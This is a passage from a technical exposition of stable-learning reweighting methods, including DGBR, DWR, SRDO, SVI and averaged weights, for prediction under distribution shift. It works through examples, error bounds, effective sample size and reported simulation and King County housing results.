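The idea comes from causal inference. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a private room helps patients survive. Of its 100 patients, 50 had a private room, and 40 of those 50 also received an effective drug. Only 10 of the 50 patients in shared rooms received it. Patients survive with probability 0.8 if they had the drug and 0.4 if they did not, whatever their room. The survival rates are then

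private rooms: (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 50 = 72%

shared rooms: (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 50 = 48%

The whole gap comes from the drug.

In causal inference, the room is the *treatment* T, the feature whose effect the hospital wants to measure, and the drug is a *covariate*. *Covariate balancing* weights the patients so that the covariates have the same distribution with and without the treatment. A common version minimises the squared difference between the weighted means of the covariates x in the two groups:

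‖ Σ_{T=1} wᵢxᵢ / Σ_{T=1} wᵢ − Σ_{T=0} wᵢxᵢ / Σ_{T=0} wᵢ ‖²

With equal weights, 80% of the patients in private rooms had the drug and 20% of the others did, so this loss is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

S denotes the drug and V the room. If the two were independent, each combination would contain 25 of the 100 patients, so its weight is 25 divided by the number of patients actually in it.

| | V = 1 (private room) | V = 0 (shared room) |
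|---|---|---|
| S = 1 (drug) | 40 patients, weight 0.625 | 10 patients, weight 2.5 |
| S = 0 (no drug) | 10 patients, weight 2.5 | 40 patients, weight 0.625 |

With these weights, the survival rate is 60% in both kinds of room and the balancing loss is zero. An older method, which Kuang and colleagues trace to Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin in 1983, gives equivalent weights. It divides 1 by the probability that a patient would get the kind of room they had, given whether they received the drug. The results, 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, are twice the weights in the table, but only the ratios matter.

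### Every feature in turn as the treatment

A causal study usually has one treatment, and the analyst knows which other features to control for. In stable learning, any feature might turn out to be stable. The 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues therefore treats each feature in turn as the treatment and looks for a single set of weights that balances all the others every time. For p yes-or-no features, this *global balancing* minimises

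Σⱼ ‖ mean_w(X₋ⱼ | Xⱼ = 1) − mean_w(X₋ⱼ | Xⱼ = 0) ‖²

where X₋ⱼ stands for all features except the j-th and mean_w is a weighted mean. In the hospital table, the weights that balance the drug between rooms also balance the rooms between patients with and without the drug. The drug's own effect survives the weighting, with survival rates of 80% and 40% as before.

Kuang and colleagues prove that weights of 1/P(x) bring this loss to zero when data are unlimited. In the table these weights are 2.5 and 10, or 0.625 and 2.5 after division by their mean of 4. They make every combination of feature values equally common, so all the features become independent. The weights depend only on the features, so they leave the distribution of Y given S alone. With a tilde for probabilities in the weighted data,

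P̃(Y | V = v) = Σₛ P(Y | s) P̃(s | v) = Σₛ P(Y | s) P̃(s) = P̃(Y)

The middle step uses the independence of S and V. The result means that V alone no longer gives information about the outcome.

The basic algorithm combines the balancing loss with a weighted logistic regression. It also penalises large coefficients, large squared weights (so that a few patients don't dominate) and any departure of the weights' sum from 1 (so that they don't all shrink to zero). With many features, balancing becomes difficult, so Kuang and colleagues add an *auto-encoder*, a neural network that compresses the features into a short code and reconstructs the features from it. They call the result Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR). It works as follows:

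1. Start with random sample weights, regression coefficients and auto-encoder.
2. For each feature, set that feature to zero, encode the remaining ones, and compare the weighted mean code of examples with and without the feature. Adjust the sample weights to lower the total objective, which includes these differences.
3. Keep the sample weights fixed and refit the logistic regression, which predicts the outcome from the code.
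4. Adjust the auto-encoder to reduce the prediction loss, the imbalance and the reconstruction error together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops falling.

Learning the weights and the model together shifts some weight away from hard cases in step 2, because lowering the weight of a badly predicted patient reduces the weighted prediction loss, whereas distributionally robust optimisation gives hard cases more weight. The weights from step 2 then depend on the outcome as well as the features, so the proof that P(Y | S) stays the same no longer applies exactly. A developer can avoid this by learning the weights first and fitting the model afterwards.

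The loss can also be zero when the features are not independent, because it compares them only in pairs. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent coin flips, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and V matches the outcome 90% of the time. Any two of the three features are independent, so the loss is already zero with equal weights, even though V predicts the outcome well. Kuang and colleagues note that a developer can include products of features in the loss, which would detect the dependence in this example, but the number of products grows quickly with the number of features.

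### What independence does for a model of the wrong form

In the hospital example, an ordinary unweighted regression on both features would have given the room a coefficient of zero. S takes only two values there, so a straight line can represent any relation between S and the outcome. Weighting becomes useful when the model cannot represent the true relation.

Let S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = S². For example, S could be low, normal or high body temperature, and Y could be whether complications occur, which they do at both extremes. V is a yes-or-no feature that agrees with Y in 90% of training cases and is otherwise unrelated to S. The developer fits a model that is linear in S and V.

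The best straight line through the three values of S is flat, so S gets a coefficient of zero and ERM uses only V. It predicts 0.95 when V = 1 and 0.18 when V = 0, and its mean squared error is about 0.09. If V agrees with Y in only 10% of test cases, the same predictions have an error of about 0.67.

Weighting the data until S and V are independent also makes V independent of Y. The model then predicts the mean of Y, 2/3, for everyone. Its error is the variance of Y, 2/9 (about 0.22), which doesn't depend on V.

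| Model | Squared error, 90% agreement | Squared error, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, linear in S and V | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted, linear in S and V | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Model that includes S² | 0 | 0 |

No linear model has a lower average error over these two environments. The error of any fixed model is linear in the rate of agreement, so its average over 90% and 10% equals its error at 50%. At 50%, V carries no information, and the lowest error a linear model can reach is 0.22. But ERM is more accurate than the reweighted model wherever the agreement is above about 71%, so a developer who expects only mild shifts would lose accuracy by reweighting. The last row of the table shows that correcting the model, where possible, does better than both.

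### Decorrelated weighting regression

In their 2020 paper on misspecification, Kuang and colleagues extend the approach to numerical features with *decorrelated weighting regression* (DWR). Their loss is the sum of the squared weighted covariances between features:

Σ_{j≠k} [ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ − ((1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ) × ((1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ) ]²

where the n weights average 1. In the hospital table, the covariance of S and V is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 with equal weights, and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 with weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

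One solution, given enough data, is to divide the product of the features' separate densities by their joint density. Unlike weights of 1/P(x), this keeps the distribution of each feature as it was. If 90% of the patients are adults, for example, 90% of the weighted patients are adults too, whereas 1/P(x) would turn the sample into half adults and half children. Many other weightings also have zero covariances. To choose among them, DWR prefers weights with a small sum of squares, and Kuang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for suitable penalty settings. The steps are:

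1. Set every weight to 1 and every regression coefficient to 0.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and change the weights by gradient descent. The objective combines the weighted squared error, the covariance loss, the penalty on squared weights and a penalty that keeps the mean weight near 1.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the coefficients by gradient descent, to lower the weighted squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size.
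4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

Each round takes time proportional to np², because there are about p²/2 pairs of features.

Zero covariance is weaker than independence, which causes a problem in the example with Y = S². S and V are already uncorrelated because V is equally common at S = −1 and S = 1. The covariance loss is therefore zero from the start, and minimizing it doesn't require changing the weights. With equal weights, the regression is ERM, with errors of 0.09 and 0.67.

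Kuang and colleagues suggest adding polynomial terms to the loss. If S² is included as an extra column, its covariance with V is 0.18, and DWR would reweight the data to remove it. But a developer who thought of S² could also add it to the model, which would then have no error. StableNet, a later method for images, addresses the same weakness by decorrelating random nonlinear functions of the features.

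### Shuffling the columns

Shen and colleagues aim at full independence with a *sample reweighted decorrelation operator* (SRDO). They create a data set with independent features and train a classifier to tell it from the real one:

1. Build an artificial example by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's column in the training data, separately for each feature. Repeat until there are as many artificial examples as real ones.
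2. Label the artificial examples 1 and the real ones 0, and train a classifier that outputs the probability q(x) that an example with features x is artificial.
3. Give each real example the weight q(x) / (1 − q(x)), then divide all the weights by their mean.
4. Fit any model that accepts sample weights.

For the 100 patients, the artificial data contain about 25 patients with each combination. Among patients who had the drug and a private room, about 25 are artificial and 40 are real, so a perfect classifier gives them q = 25/65, and the weight is 25/40 = 0.625. For patients who had the drug and a shared room, q is 25/35 and the weight is 2.5.

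In the example with Y = S², the ideal weights range from 0.41 for S = 0 with V = 0 to 6.33 for S = 0 with V = 1. SRDO can find them, but only with a suitable classifier. Each column has the same distribution in the real and the artificial data, so a classifier that adds up separate contributions from the features, such as plain logistic regression, cannot distinguish the two datasets. It outputs one half for every example, which makes all the weights equal. Xu and colleagues used a small neural network in their implementation and limited the weights to a range such as 1/10 to 10.

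SRDO computes its weights from the features alone, so the same weights can serve several prediction tasks. For logistic regression, however, Shen and colleagues adjust the weights in a way that depends on the outcome. Near its solution, logistic regression behaves like a least-squares regression that already weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so they divide the SRDO weight by this factor. For a prediction of 0.99, that multiplies the weight by about 100, so they suggest leaving out examples that the model predicts with high confidence.

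A fourth approach selects examples instead of weighting them. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a *fractional factorial design*, a tool from the statistics of experiments that lists a small set of feature combinations in which every feature is balanced against the others. For ten yes-or-no features, the method uses 128 of the 1,024 possible combinations and looks for one training example to match each. If it finds them all, each feature in the selected subset is uncorrelated with any product of up to three others. In the paper's simulation, global balancing removed the correlation between V and the stable features but left V correlated with an omitted product of two stable features. Selecting a subset removed most of that correlation too. However, the method can discard much of the data. In the example of the 100 hospital patients, a balanced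 subset can contain at most 10 patients with each combination, so at least 60 are discarded.

### How correlation amplifies a small error

The example with Y = S² has a large misspecification. Shen and colleagues show that even a small one can do great damage if the features are strongly correlated. In their setting, the linear model misses only noise and a term b(x), which is never larger than δ in either direction. With unlimited training data, and features scaled so that the vector x has a length of at most 1, the distance between the fitted and true coefficients is at most

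2δ/γ + δ

where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary least. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, it is 1 − ρ, the variance of (X₁ − X₂)/√2 when ρ is positive. The factor 1/γ is 1 for uncorrelated features, 3.2 for a correlation of 0.9 and 10 for a correlation of 0.99.

To see where the factor comes from, take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99. Suppose the linear model misses a term that is 0.1 when X₁ exceeds X₂ and −0.1 otherwise. In the training data, X₁ − X₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so approximating the missing term takes large coefficients. The regression adds about 0.56 to the coefficient of X₁ and subtracts the same from that of X₂. This reduces the root-mean-square training error due to the missing term from 0.1 to 0.06. But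 in an environment where the features are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of X₁ − X₂ is ten times as large, and the error rises to 0.72.

Suitable weights make the features uncorrelated and bring γ close to 1, so that a misspecification of size δ causes a coefficient error of about the same order. The bound for finite data has a second term, which comes from noise in the outcome:

δ/γ̃ + σ √(E[w²]) / (γ̃ √n), up to constant factors

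Here γ̃ refers to the weighted data, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of examples. Unequal weights raise E[w²]. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so reweighting makes most sense for large data sets with strongly correlated features.

The bound does not depend on which features are stable. SRDO and the other algorithms try to remove every correlation, including those among the stable features. With five stable and five unstable features, there are 45 pairs, and only 25 of them link a stable feature to an unstable one. Part of the increase in E[w²] therefore comes from removing correlations that don't involve V.

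### Which features keep a coefficient

Xu and colleagues interpret the algorithms as a way to select features. They ask which features have non-zero coefficients in a linear regression on the weighted data, if the weights make the features exactly independent and the data are unlimited. With independent features, the regression deals with each feature separately, and the coefficient of Xᵢ is

Cov_w(Xᵢ, Y) / Var_w(Xᵢ)

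The first theorem shows that a feature Xᵢ outside the minimal stable variable set gets a regression coefficient of zero under any weighting that makes the features independent. The expected value of Y given all the features depends only on the other features. The weighting makes Xᵢ independent of those, so its covariance with Y is zero, and so is its coefficient. This holds even if the true relation is far from linear.

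The second theorem is weaker. For each feature in the minimal stable set, at least one such weighting gives a non-zero coefficient, but an algorithm may choose a different weighting. In the example with Y = S², SRDO keeps the symmetric distribution of S, so S gets a coefficient of zero even though it fully determines Y. A weighting that also made S = 1 three times as common as S = −1 would give it a coefficient of 0.2. Xu and colleagues describe such failures as very rare, but medicine has familiar examples in which both extremes of a variable are harmful. Under ideal conditions, then, all features with non-zero coefficients belong to the minimal stable set, but discarding the rest may remove others that belong to it too.

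Finding a stable feature also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The lopsided weighting that detects S produces a linear model with a squared error of 0.25 on the original mix of cases, slightly worse than the 0.22 of the model that ignores S. The benefit comes from a second stage, in which the developer discards the features with small coefficients and trains a flexible model on the rest. In this example, such a model could learn Y = S² exactly.

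In practice, the weights are estimated, and Xu and colleagues bound the squared error of the coefficients by two main terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second is proportional to the mean squared error of the weights, so more data reduce it only if they also improve the weights. Xu and colleagues expect DWR to have more trouble with the second term because DWR mainly removes linear correlation.

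### Overlap

As in distributionally robust optimisation, weights can't supply a kind of example that the data lack. If every patient with the drug had a private room and nobody else did, no weights could separate the two features. (Putting all the weight on patients who had both would bring their covariance to zero, but only by making both features constant. The penalty on squared weights discourages this.)

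The theory therefore needs an *overlap* condition. In the 2018 paper, Kuang and colleagues require that each yes-or-no feature can take either value, whatever the values of the others:

0 < P(Xⱼ = 1 | X₋ⱼ) < 1 for every j

Kuang and colleagues prove that overlap implies a positive probability for all 2^p combinations of p binary features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so a data set with 2,000 examples can contain at most 0.2% of the combinations of twenty features. They accept that overlap is a strong assumption and that exact balancing weights are unavailable for large p. They measure the remaining imbalance by the largest difference in any feature's weighted frequency between examples with and without another feature. When half of the combinations are missing from the data, this difference can reach its maximum of 1.

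Removing the correlation between pairs of features requires far fewer combinations of feature values than making all the features independent. For three yes-or-no features, the four combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough to make every pair independent. But any two of the features then determine the third, so removing pairwise correlation does not protect against an outcome that depends on two features jointly.

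Even when every combination occurs, the weights become more extreme as the number of features grows. Suppose there are five separate pairs of features, each with the same 40, 10, 10, 40 split as the drug and the room. An example's weight is the product of its weights for the five pairs. An example with the common pattern in all five gets a weight of 0.625⁵, or about 0.1, while the one example in 3,125 with the rare pattern in all five gets 2.5⁵, or about 98.

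Numerical features have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues require a positive density for every combination of values, while Shen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the ratio of a uniform density to the training density stays within fixed limits. A condition of the stronger kind matters because two normally distributed features have a positive density everywhere, but if their correlation is 0.5 or more, the weights that make them independent have an infinite mean square. The noise term in Shen and colleagues' bound is then infinite too. Capping the weights avoids this but leaves some of the correlation in place.

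Imperfect balance also weakens the guarantee for DGBR. Kuang and colleagues bound the model's expected loss on a distribution with independent features, and one term of the bound is

2 × (largest expected loss at any x) × Σₓ |P̃(x) − Πⱼ P̃(xⱼ)|

The sum measures how far the weighted data are from independence. For the 100 patients with equal weights, it is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, so the term is 1.2 times the largest expected loss, which is too high for the bound to be informative. The bound becomes informative only when the weights nearly balance the data.

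Kuang and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. For their test on advertising data, they kept only features present in between 20% and 80% of the examples. They also argue that the auto-encoder makes overlap easier to achieve because it leaves fewer dimensions to balance. They support this with a lemma by Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which shows that some mapping to a lower dimension approximately preserves the distances between all the points. But the lemma doesn't show that a trained auto-encoder is such a mapping, or that every combination of codes occurs. A code can also mix stable and unstable features, and then the unstable ones can't be dropped.

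### From independent features to even accuracy

These algorithms promote even accuracy indirectly, because the variance of error across environments can't be measured, or directly minimised, on one pooled data set. Independent features lead to a coefficient of zero for V, and a model without V has errors that don't depend on how V correlates with S. Even accuracy also depends on the invariance assumption, which keeps the relation between S and the outcome fixed across environments.

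Even with perfect weights, the error of a model with the wrong form varies with the distribution of S. In the example with Y = S², the reweighted model's squared error is 0.22 when a third of the cases have S = 0 and 0.33 when two thirds do.

Making features independent can't make up for a failure of the invariance assumption. The registry in the earlier example was more likely to keep records in which V matched the outcome. Half of the patients survived at every value of S, so if V was independent of S before this selection, it still is afterwards. The ideal weights are then all equal, so the reweighted model relies on V as heavily as ERM does.

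## What reweighting gains and costs on simulated and tabular data

### Simulations with a planted correlation

Even ideal weights fail when selection depends on the outcome, yet Kuang and colleagues used such selection to create the environments in their first simulation of 2018. They generated 20, 40 or 80 yes-or-no features, 40% of them stable, and trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples. The outcome depended on some stable features individually and on others through products of two features. The probability of keeping an example whose unstable features agreed with the outcome, r, was 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 in training and took a range of values in testing.

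They point out that this design breaks their assumption. In a second simulation, they satisfied the assumption by leaving out the noise and selecting examples by how well V matched a combination of stable features. The methods ranked in the same order both times, so the broken assumption does not account for the gains. Global balancing gave more even errors than plain logistic regression, as did the full method (DGBR) compared with logistic regression on an auto-encoder's codes. DGBR did best overall.

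The baselines were weak, though. All were versions of logistic regression, and the plain version cannot represent the products of features that helped determine the outcome.

Shen and colleagues give exact figures for SRDO, which learns its weights by distinguishing real examples from shuffled ones. They generated ten normally distributed features in five pairs, with the same correlation within every pair. The outcome was nearly linear in the features, with noise of standard deviation 1. They trained at one correlation and tested at several others. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over the test environments, with the stability error in brackets.

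| Training correlation | Training examples | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 0.9 | 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

Noise alone produces an error of about 1. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.9, SRDO removed about half of the error above that level and more than two-thirds of the spread. With 500 examples, SRDO was no more accurate than least squares and its coefficients were further from the true ones, although its errors were still slightly more even. Four regressions with penalties on the coefficients, two of them designed for correlated features, stayed within 0.02 of least squares in average error throughout.

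Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. Neither method's error falls steadily as the data set grows, which suggests that chance differences between simulated data sets are not much smaller than the gains. Shen and colleagues also used the most accurate of 30 fits for the prediction errors, which favours methods whose estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

The published formula for the simulation also cannot explain why SRDO's coefficients came closer to the true coefficients, β. The formula includes a term Xv in the outcome, where v is the direction in which the features vary least. The linear model is supposed to miss this term, but Xv is linear in the features. A regression on such data therefore estimates β + v, and weights that depend only on the features cannot change that expectation. The simulation must have differed from the published formula in some way.

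### Choosing features

Xu and colleagues tested reweighting as a way of selecting features in their simulation, which has five stable and five unstable features. They compared it with other methods, including simple correlation, mutual information, the lasso, random forests and XGBoost. For each method, they ranked the ten features, trained a small neural network on the top five and tested it in the same ten environments as before.

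DWR, which removes pairwise covariances, and SRDO ranked the stable features higher than the other methods did. Networks trained on the features they selected also had the lowest average error and the smallest spread. When the outcome contained the output of a random neural network and the unstable correlation was strong, DWR often selected the wrong features. SRDO did much better, as expected of a method that also targets non-linear dependence.

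Tree methods struggled here because two of the unstable features lay very close to f(S), the predictable part of the outcome, so one split on such a feature was as useful as several splits on the stable ones. But the test used XGBoost only to rank features, so it does not show how well XGBoost would have predicted from all ten. Every method also had the advantage of a known number of stable features, exactly five, which a developer with real data would have to guess.

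### Effective sample size

SRDO's failure with 500 examples has a simple cause. Weighting makes some examples count for more than others, so the data set behaves like a smaller one. The usual measure of this loss is Leslie Kish's *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all outcomes have the same noise variance σ², their weighted mean has sampling variance σ²/n_eff, the same as a plain mean of n_eff cases.

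Take the 100 hospital patients again, with cell counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40 for the combinations of drug and room. The weights are 0.625 for the 80 patients in the large cells and 2.5 for the 20 in the small ones. They sum to 100, and their squares sum to 80 × 0.391 + 20 × 6.25 = 156.25, so

n_eff = 100² / 156.25 = 64

With counts of 49, 1, 1 and 49, each patient in a large cell gets a weight of 0.51 and each patient in a small cell gets a weight of 25, so the effective sample size is about 8. The two patients in the small cells carry half the total weight, so one unusual recovery could change the result.

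For two evenly split yes-or-no features with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is n_eff = n(1 − ρ²). The correlations in the two examples are 0.6 and 0.96. If the data contain several separate pairs like this, their factors of 1 − ρ² multiply. Five pairs with a correlation of 0.6 leave 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107 of the sample, or about 107 out of 1,000 examples, and ten pairs leave about 12.

Least squares also loses precision when features are correlated, so the fair question is how much weighting adds to that loss. Suppose the linear model is correct, the features take the values −1 and 1, and the weights are exact. In a large sample, the variance of each coefficient is

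σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)) for least squares, and σ² / n_eff for the weighted regression

With one pair of features, least squares and the weighted regression have equal variance, and in the hospital table they even give identical coefficients. With five pairs and 1,000 examples, each least squares coefficient still has a variance of σ²/640, because only the correlation within its own pair affects it. In the weighted regression the variance is σ²/107, six times as much, because all five correlations raise the variance of every coefficient.

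Numerical features can be worse, because when the exact weights have an infinite mean square, the effective share of the sample shrinks towards zero as n grows. All the correlations in Shen and colleagues' simulation were high enough to make the mean square infinite, so SRDO made any gains there with estimated weights that were less extreme than the exact ones.

### Bias, estimation variance and variance across environments

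Reweighting is meant to reduce variance across environments, but it increases estimation variance. *Variance across environments*, which the stability error measures, is how much the error of one fitted model changes from one test set to another. *Estimation variance* is how much a fitted model would change if the developer drew another training set of the same size from the same distribution.

In return, reweighting reduces *bias*, the part of the coefficients' error that remains however large the training set is. In Shen and colleagues' error bound, the misspecification term is the bias. The noise term reflects estimation variance and is proportional to 1/√n_eff, because the mean squared weight divided by n equals 1/n_eff when the weights average 1.

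For the five pairs, suppose misspecification shifts a least-squares coefficient by 0.1, weighting removes the shift, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With n examples, the expected squared error of the coefficient is then 0.01 + 1/(0.64n) for least squares and 1/(0.107n) for the weighted regression. Weighting has the lower expected error once n exceeds about 775, or about 3,100 if the shift is only 0.05.

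A 2022 simulation by Yu and colleagues shows a clear downside of reweighting. The stable features had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and the outcome was linear apart from a product of three stable features. They created environments by selecting examples according to how closely an unstable feature followed f(S) or its opposite. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | 1,000 examples: average / stability / worst | 2,000 examples: average / stability / worst |
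|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 / 0.084 / 0.572 | 0.428 / 0.084 / 0.554 |
| DWR | 0.586 / 0.043 / 0.676 | 0.421 / 0.027 / 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 / 0.040 / 0.698 | 0.433 / 0.035 / 0.499 |

With 1,000 examples, both weighting methods halved the stability error, but their average errors were higher than the worst error of least squares. Their coefficients were so noisy that they predicted badly in every environment. DWR would still have had a lower, and so better, score than least squares (0.80 versus 0.86) under the 2018 tuning rule, which adds five times the stability error to the average error. With 2,000 examples, DWR was slightly more accurate than least squares on average and clearly better in the worst environment.

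In this simulation, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of n when n was small. Kuang and colleagues' method penalizes squared weights, which amounts to penalizing a small effective sample size. They found that a moderate penalty lowered both the average error and the stability error, while a very strong one raised both because it left the features unbalanced.

### Removing fewer correlations

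Much of this loss of effective sample size is unnecessary, because it comes from removing harmless correlations within S. If only one of the five pairs joined a stable feature to an unstable one, decorrelating that pair alone would keep an effective sample of 640 out of 1,000, compared with 107 when all five are decorrelated.

The developer doesn't know which features are stable. Zheyan Shen and colleagues proposed one answer at the KDD conference in 2020, a version of DWR that sorts features into groups and removes correlation only between groups. Yu and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that forming the groups requires environment labels. This requirement removes the main practical attraction of stable learning, since a developer with those labels could also use group DRO or an invariance method.

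*Sparse variable independence* (SVI), which Yu and colleagues proposed alongside the 2022 simulation, tries to learn the grouping from the outcome instead:

1. Compute DWR weights, treating every pair of features alike.
2. On the weighted data, fit a model in which each feature j has a mask μⱼ between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the expected number of features in use. A mask near 1 suggests a stable feature.
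3. Multiply the covariance of each pair in DWR's loss by 1 − μᵢμⱼ and compute new weights. For two features with masks of 0.9 the factor is 0.19, so the weights largely ignore their correlation. For masks of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.91.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the features whose masks exceed a threshold and fit an ordinary model to those alone.

The last step affects the downside of reweighting, because the final regression gives every example full weight. The reweighting only helps choose the features.

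Yu and colleagues also prove that the choice can succeed without complete independence. Their theorem concerns the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, and it requires the correlations between S and V to stay below a certain limit. Suppose an unstable feature has the same correlation with each of two independent stable features, whose effects have the same sign. The condition is then that the two correlations add up to less than 1. Correlations of 0.6 are too strong, but weights that reduced them to 0.4 would be enough. (SVI itself uses a different penalty, and its iterations have no convergence proof.)

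In the simulation with 1,000 examples, SVI had an average error of 0.356, a stability error of 0.020 and a worst error of 0.415, better than least squares on all three. Running the loop only once gave an average error of 0.374, so most of the improvement came from selecting features and refitting, and a smaller part from leaving the correlations within S intact. The same masks and penalty without any weights gave an average error of 0.498, worse than least squares, so selection alone was not enough.

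For non-linear outcomes, Yu and colleagues combined the masks with SRDO weights in a single pass. They generated the outcome with a random neural network and fitted a smaller network to it. With 15,000 examples, the average error was 0.221 for ordinary training, 0.244 for SRDO alone and 0.130 for the combination, and the stability errors were 0.080, 0.123 and 0.002 respectively. SRDO alone was less accurate and less stable than ordinary training even with this many examples. Here the masks alone did help, with an average error of 0.177.

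SVI requires that a sparse solution exists, and it uses the outcome while learning the weights, so a developer has to repeat the procedure for every prediction task. It also depends on the unstable features being only weakly correlated with one another, and in the 2022 simulations that correlation was 0.1.

### Averaging several sets of weights

In 2025 Yu and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, *sample weight averaging* (SAWA). The developer runs DWR, SRDO or SVI ten times from different random starting points and averages the ten weights that each example receives. SAWA needs no environment labels or outcomes beyond those the underlying method uses, and the runs can be done in parallel.

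The weights must make all the weighted means and covariances zero. These conditions are linear in the weights, so an average of solutions is also a solution. With ten features, any sample of more than 56 examples has infinitely many solutions if it has any. Averaging makes the weights less extreme, which raises the effective sample size.

The gain depends on how different the runs are. If each set of weights deviates from the expected set with variance 1, and the deviations of any two runs have a correlation c, the average of K sets has a variance of

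1/K + c(K − 1)/K

For K = 10 and c = 0.3 this is 0.37, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.3. Yu and colleagues saw little improvement beyond ten runs. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the runs share. If DWR's penalty on squared weights is strong enough to leave a single best solution, every run that converges finds the same weights, so averaging does not help.

The table shows their results for 1,000 training examples in two linear simulations. In the first, only the stable features are strongly correlated with one another (0.9). In the second, the correlation is 0.7 within the stable features and within the unstable ones, and the selection of examples is stronger. Each cell gives the average, stability and worst-case errors.

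| Method | Correlated stable features | Both groups correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 / 0.057 / 0.502 | 0.602 / 0.218 / 0.860 |
| DWR | 0.600 / 0.054 / 0.701 | 0.861 / 0.146 / 1.070 |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 / 0.039 / 0.586 | 0.853 / 0.127 / 1.041 |
| SRDO | 0.405 / 0.034 / 0.486 | 0.488 / 0.089 / 0.618 |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.392 / 0.036 / 0.475 | 0.465 / 0.073 / 0.578 |
| SVI | 0.376 / 0.028 / 0.441 | 0.706 / 0.263 / 0.991 |
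| SVI, averaged | 0.359 / 0.016 / 0.400 | 0.653 / 0.222 / 0.904 |

Averaging lowered the average error in every row, but DWR remained worse than least squares in both settings. SVI, the best method in the first setting, was less accurate and less stable than least squares in the second, where SRDO did best. A developer can't easily tell which setting applies, because that requires knowing which of the correlated features are unstable. Even with 15,000 examples, averaged SRDO had a higher average error than least squares when the stable features were correlated (0.418 versus 0.382).

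Averaging helped most in the non-linear simulations. With 25,000 examples and the strongest selection, an ordinary network had an average error of 0.498 and a stability error of 0.312. SRDO scored 0.469 and 0.203, and averaging improved this to 0.201 and 0.046. Distributionally robust optimisation was worse than ordinary training, at 0.569 and 0.435. *Just train twice*, a much simpler method that retrains the model with extra weight on the examples a first model predicted badly, nearly matched averaged SRDO, at 0.219 and 0.074. SVI's non-linear version beat them all at 0.126 and 0.002, and averaging lowered its average error only to 0.121.

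### One feature at a time

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, use a different method to limit the loss of effective sample size. They work at the University of Regensburg, outside the group that developed most stable learning methods, and they mainly want to find out which features matter. Their weights make one feature independent of the rest and leave all the other correlations unchanged. In the example with five pairs, this keeps an effective sample of 640 out of 1,000, whichever feature is the target.

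Fröhlich and colleagues built these weights into random forests, which average many decision trees. At each branching point, the algorithm computes separate weights for every candidate feature before evaluating a split on it. The developer sets a minimum effective sample size, which was 25% of the examples at the branching point in the paper's simulations. If the effective sample size falls below the minimum, the algorithm caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the others. Lowering the minimum helps separate features' real effects from those that only reflect correlation with other features, but it makes predictions slightly worse on data like the training set.

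In the hardest linear task, the outcome was the sum of two features plus noise. These two features had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with a third feature that did not affect the outcome. With 100 features and 5,000 training examples, an ordinary forest explained 88.5% of the variance on test data like the training data, but only 44.5% on test data where all the features were independent. The weighted forest explained 88.8% and 66.8%, respectively. With 500 training examples, weighting raised the share of variance explained on independent features from 31.5% to 51.6%.

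So a flexible model can also gain from decorrelation while losing little on familiar data, where the weighted forest never lost more than 1.8 percentage points in any setting. The gains were small where only one feature mattered, and in one noisy setting with 500 examples the weighted forest explained 7.8 points less on independent features. The test also favoured decorrelation, which aims at a distribution with independent features. Fröhlich and colleagues did not test a reversed correlation, where unstable features do the most damage.

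### Tests on real tables

Researchers deliberately built an unreliable correlation into all the simulations, and in most of them P(Y | X) is fixed by design. The simulations show that reweighting can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often real data resemble the simulations. To find out, researchers have mostly split real tables into environments by one or two of their columns.

Shen and colleagues used the King County house sales, with 16 features and the same training period (1900 to 1919) as in the test of stable adversarial learning. They tested on the training period and five later periods, each about twenty years long. SRDO had the lowest average error, and its error varied least across periods. It was about as accurate as the other methods in the first two periods and clearly more accurate in the last four. Least squares did worst. In a later test, SVI had the lowest error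 in four of the five periods after the training period.

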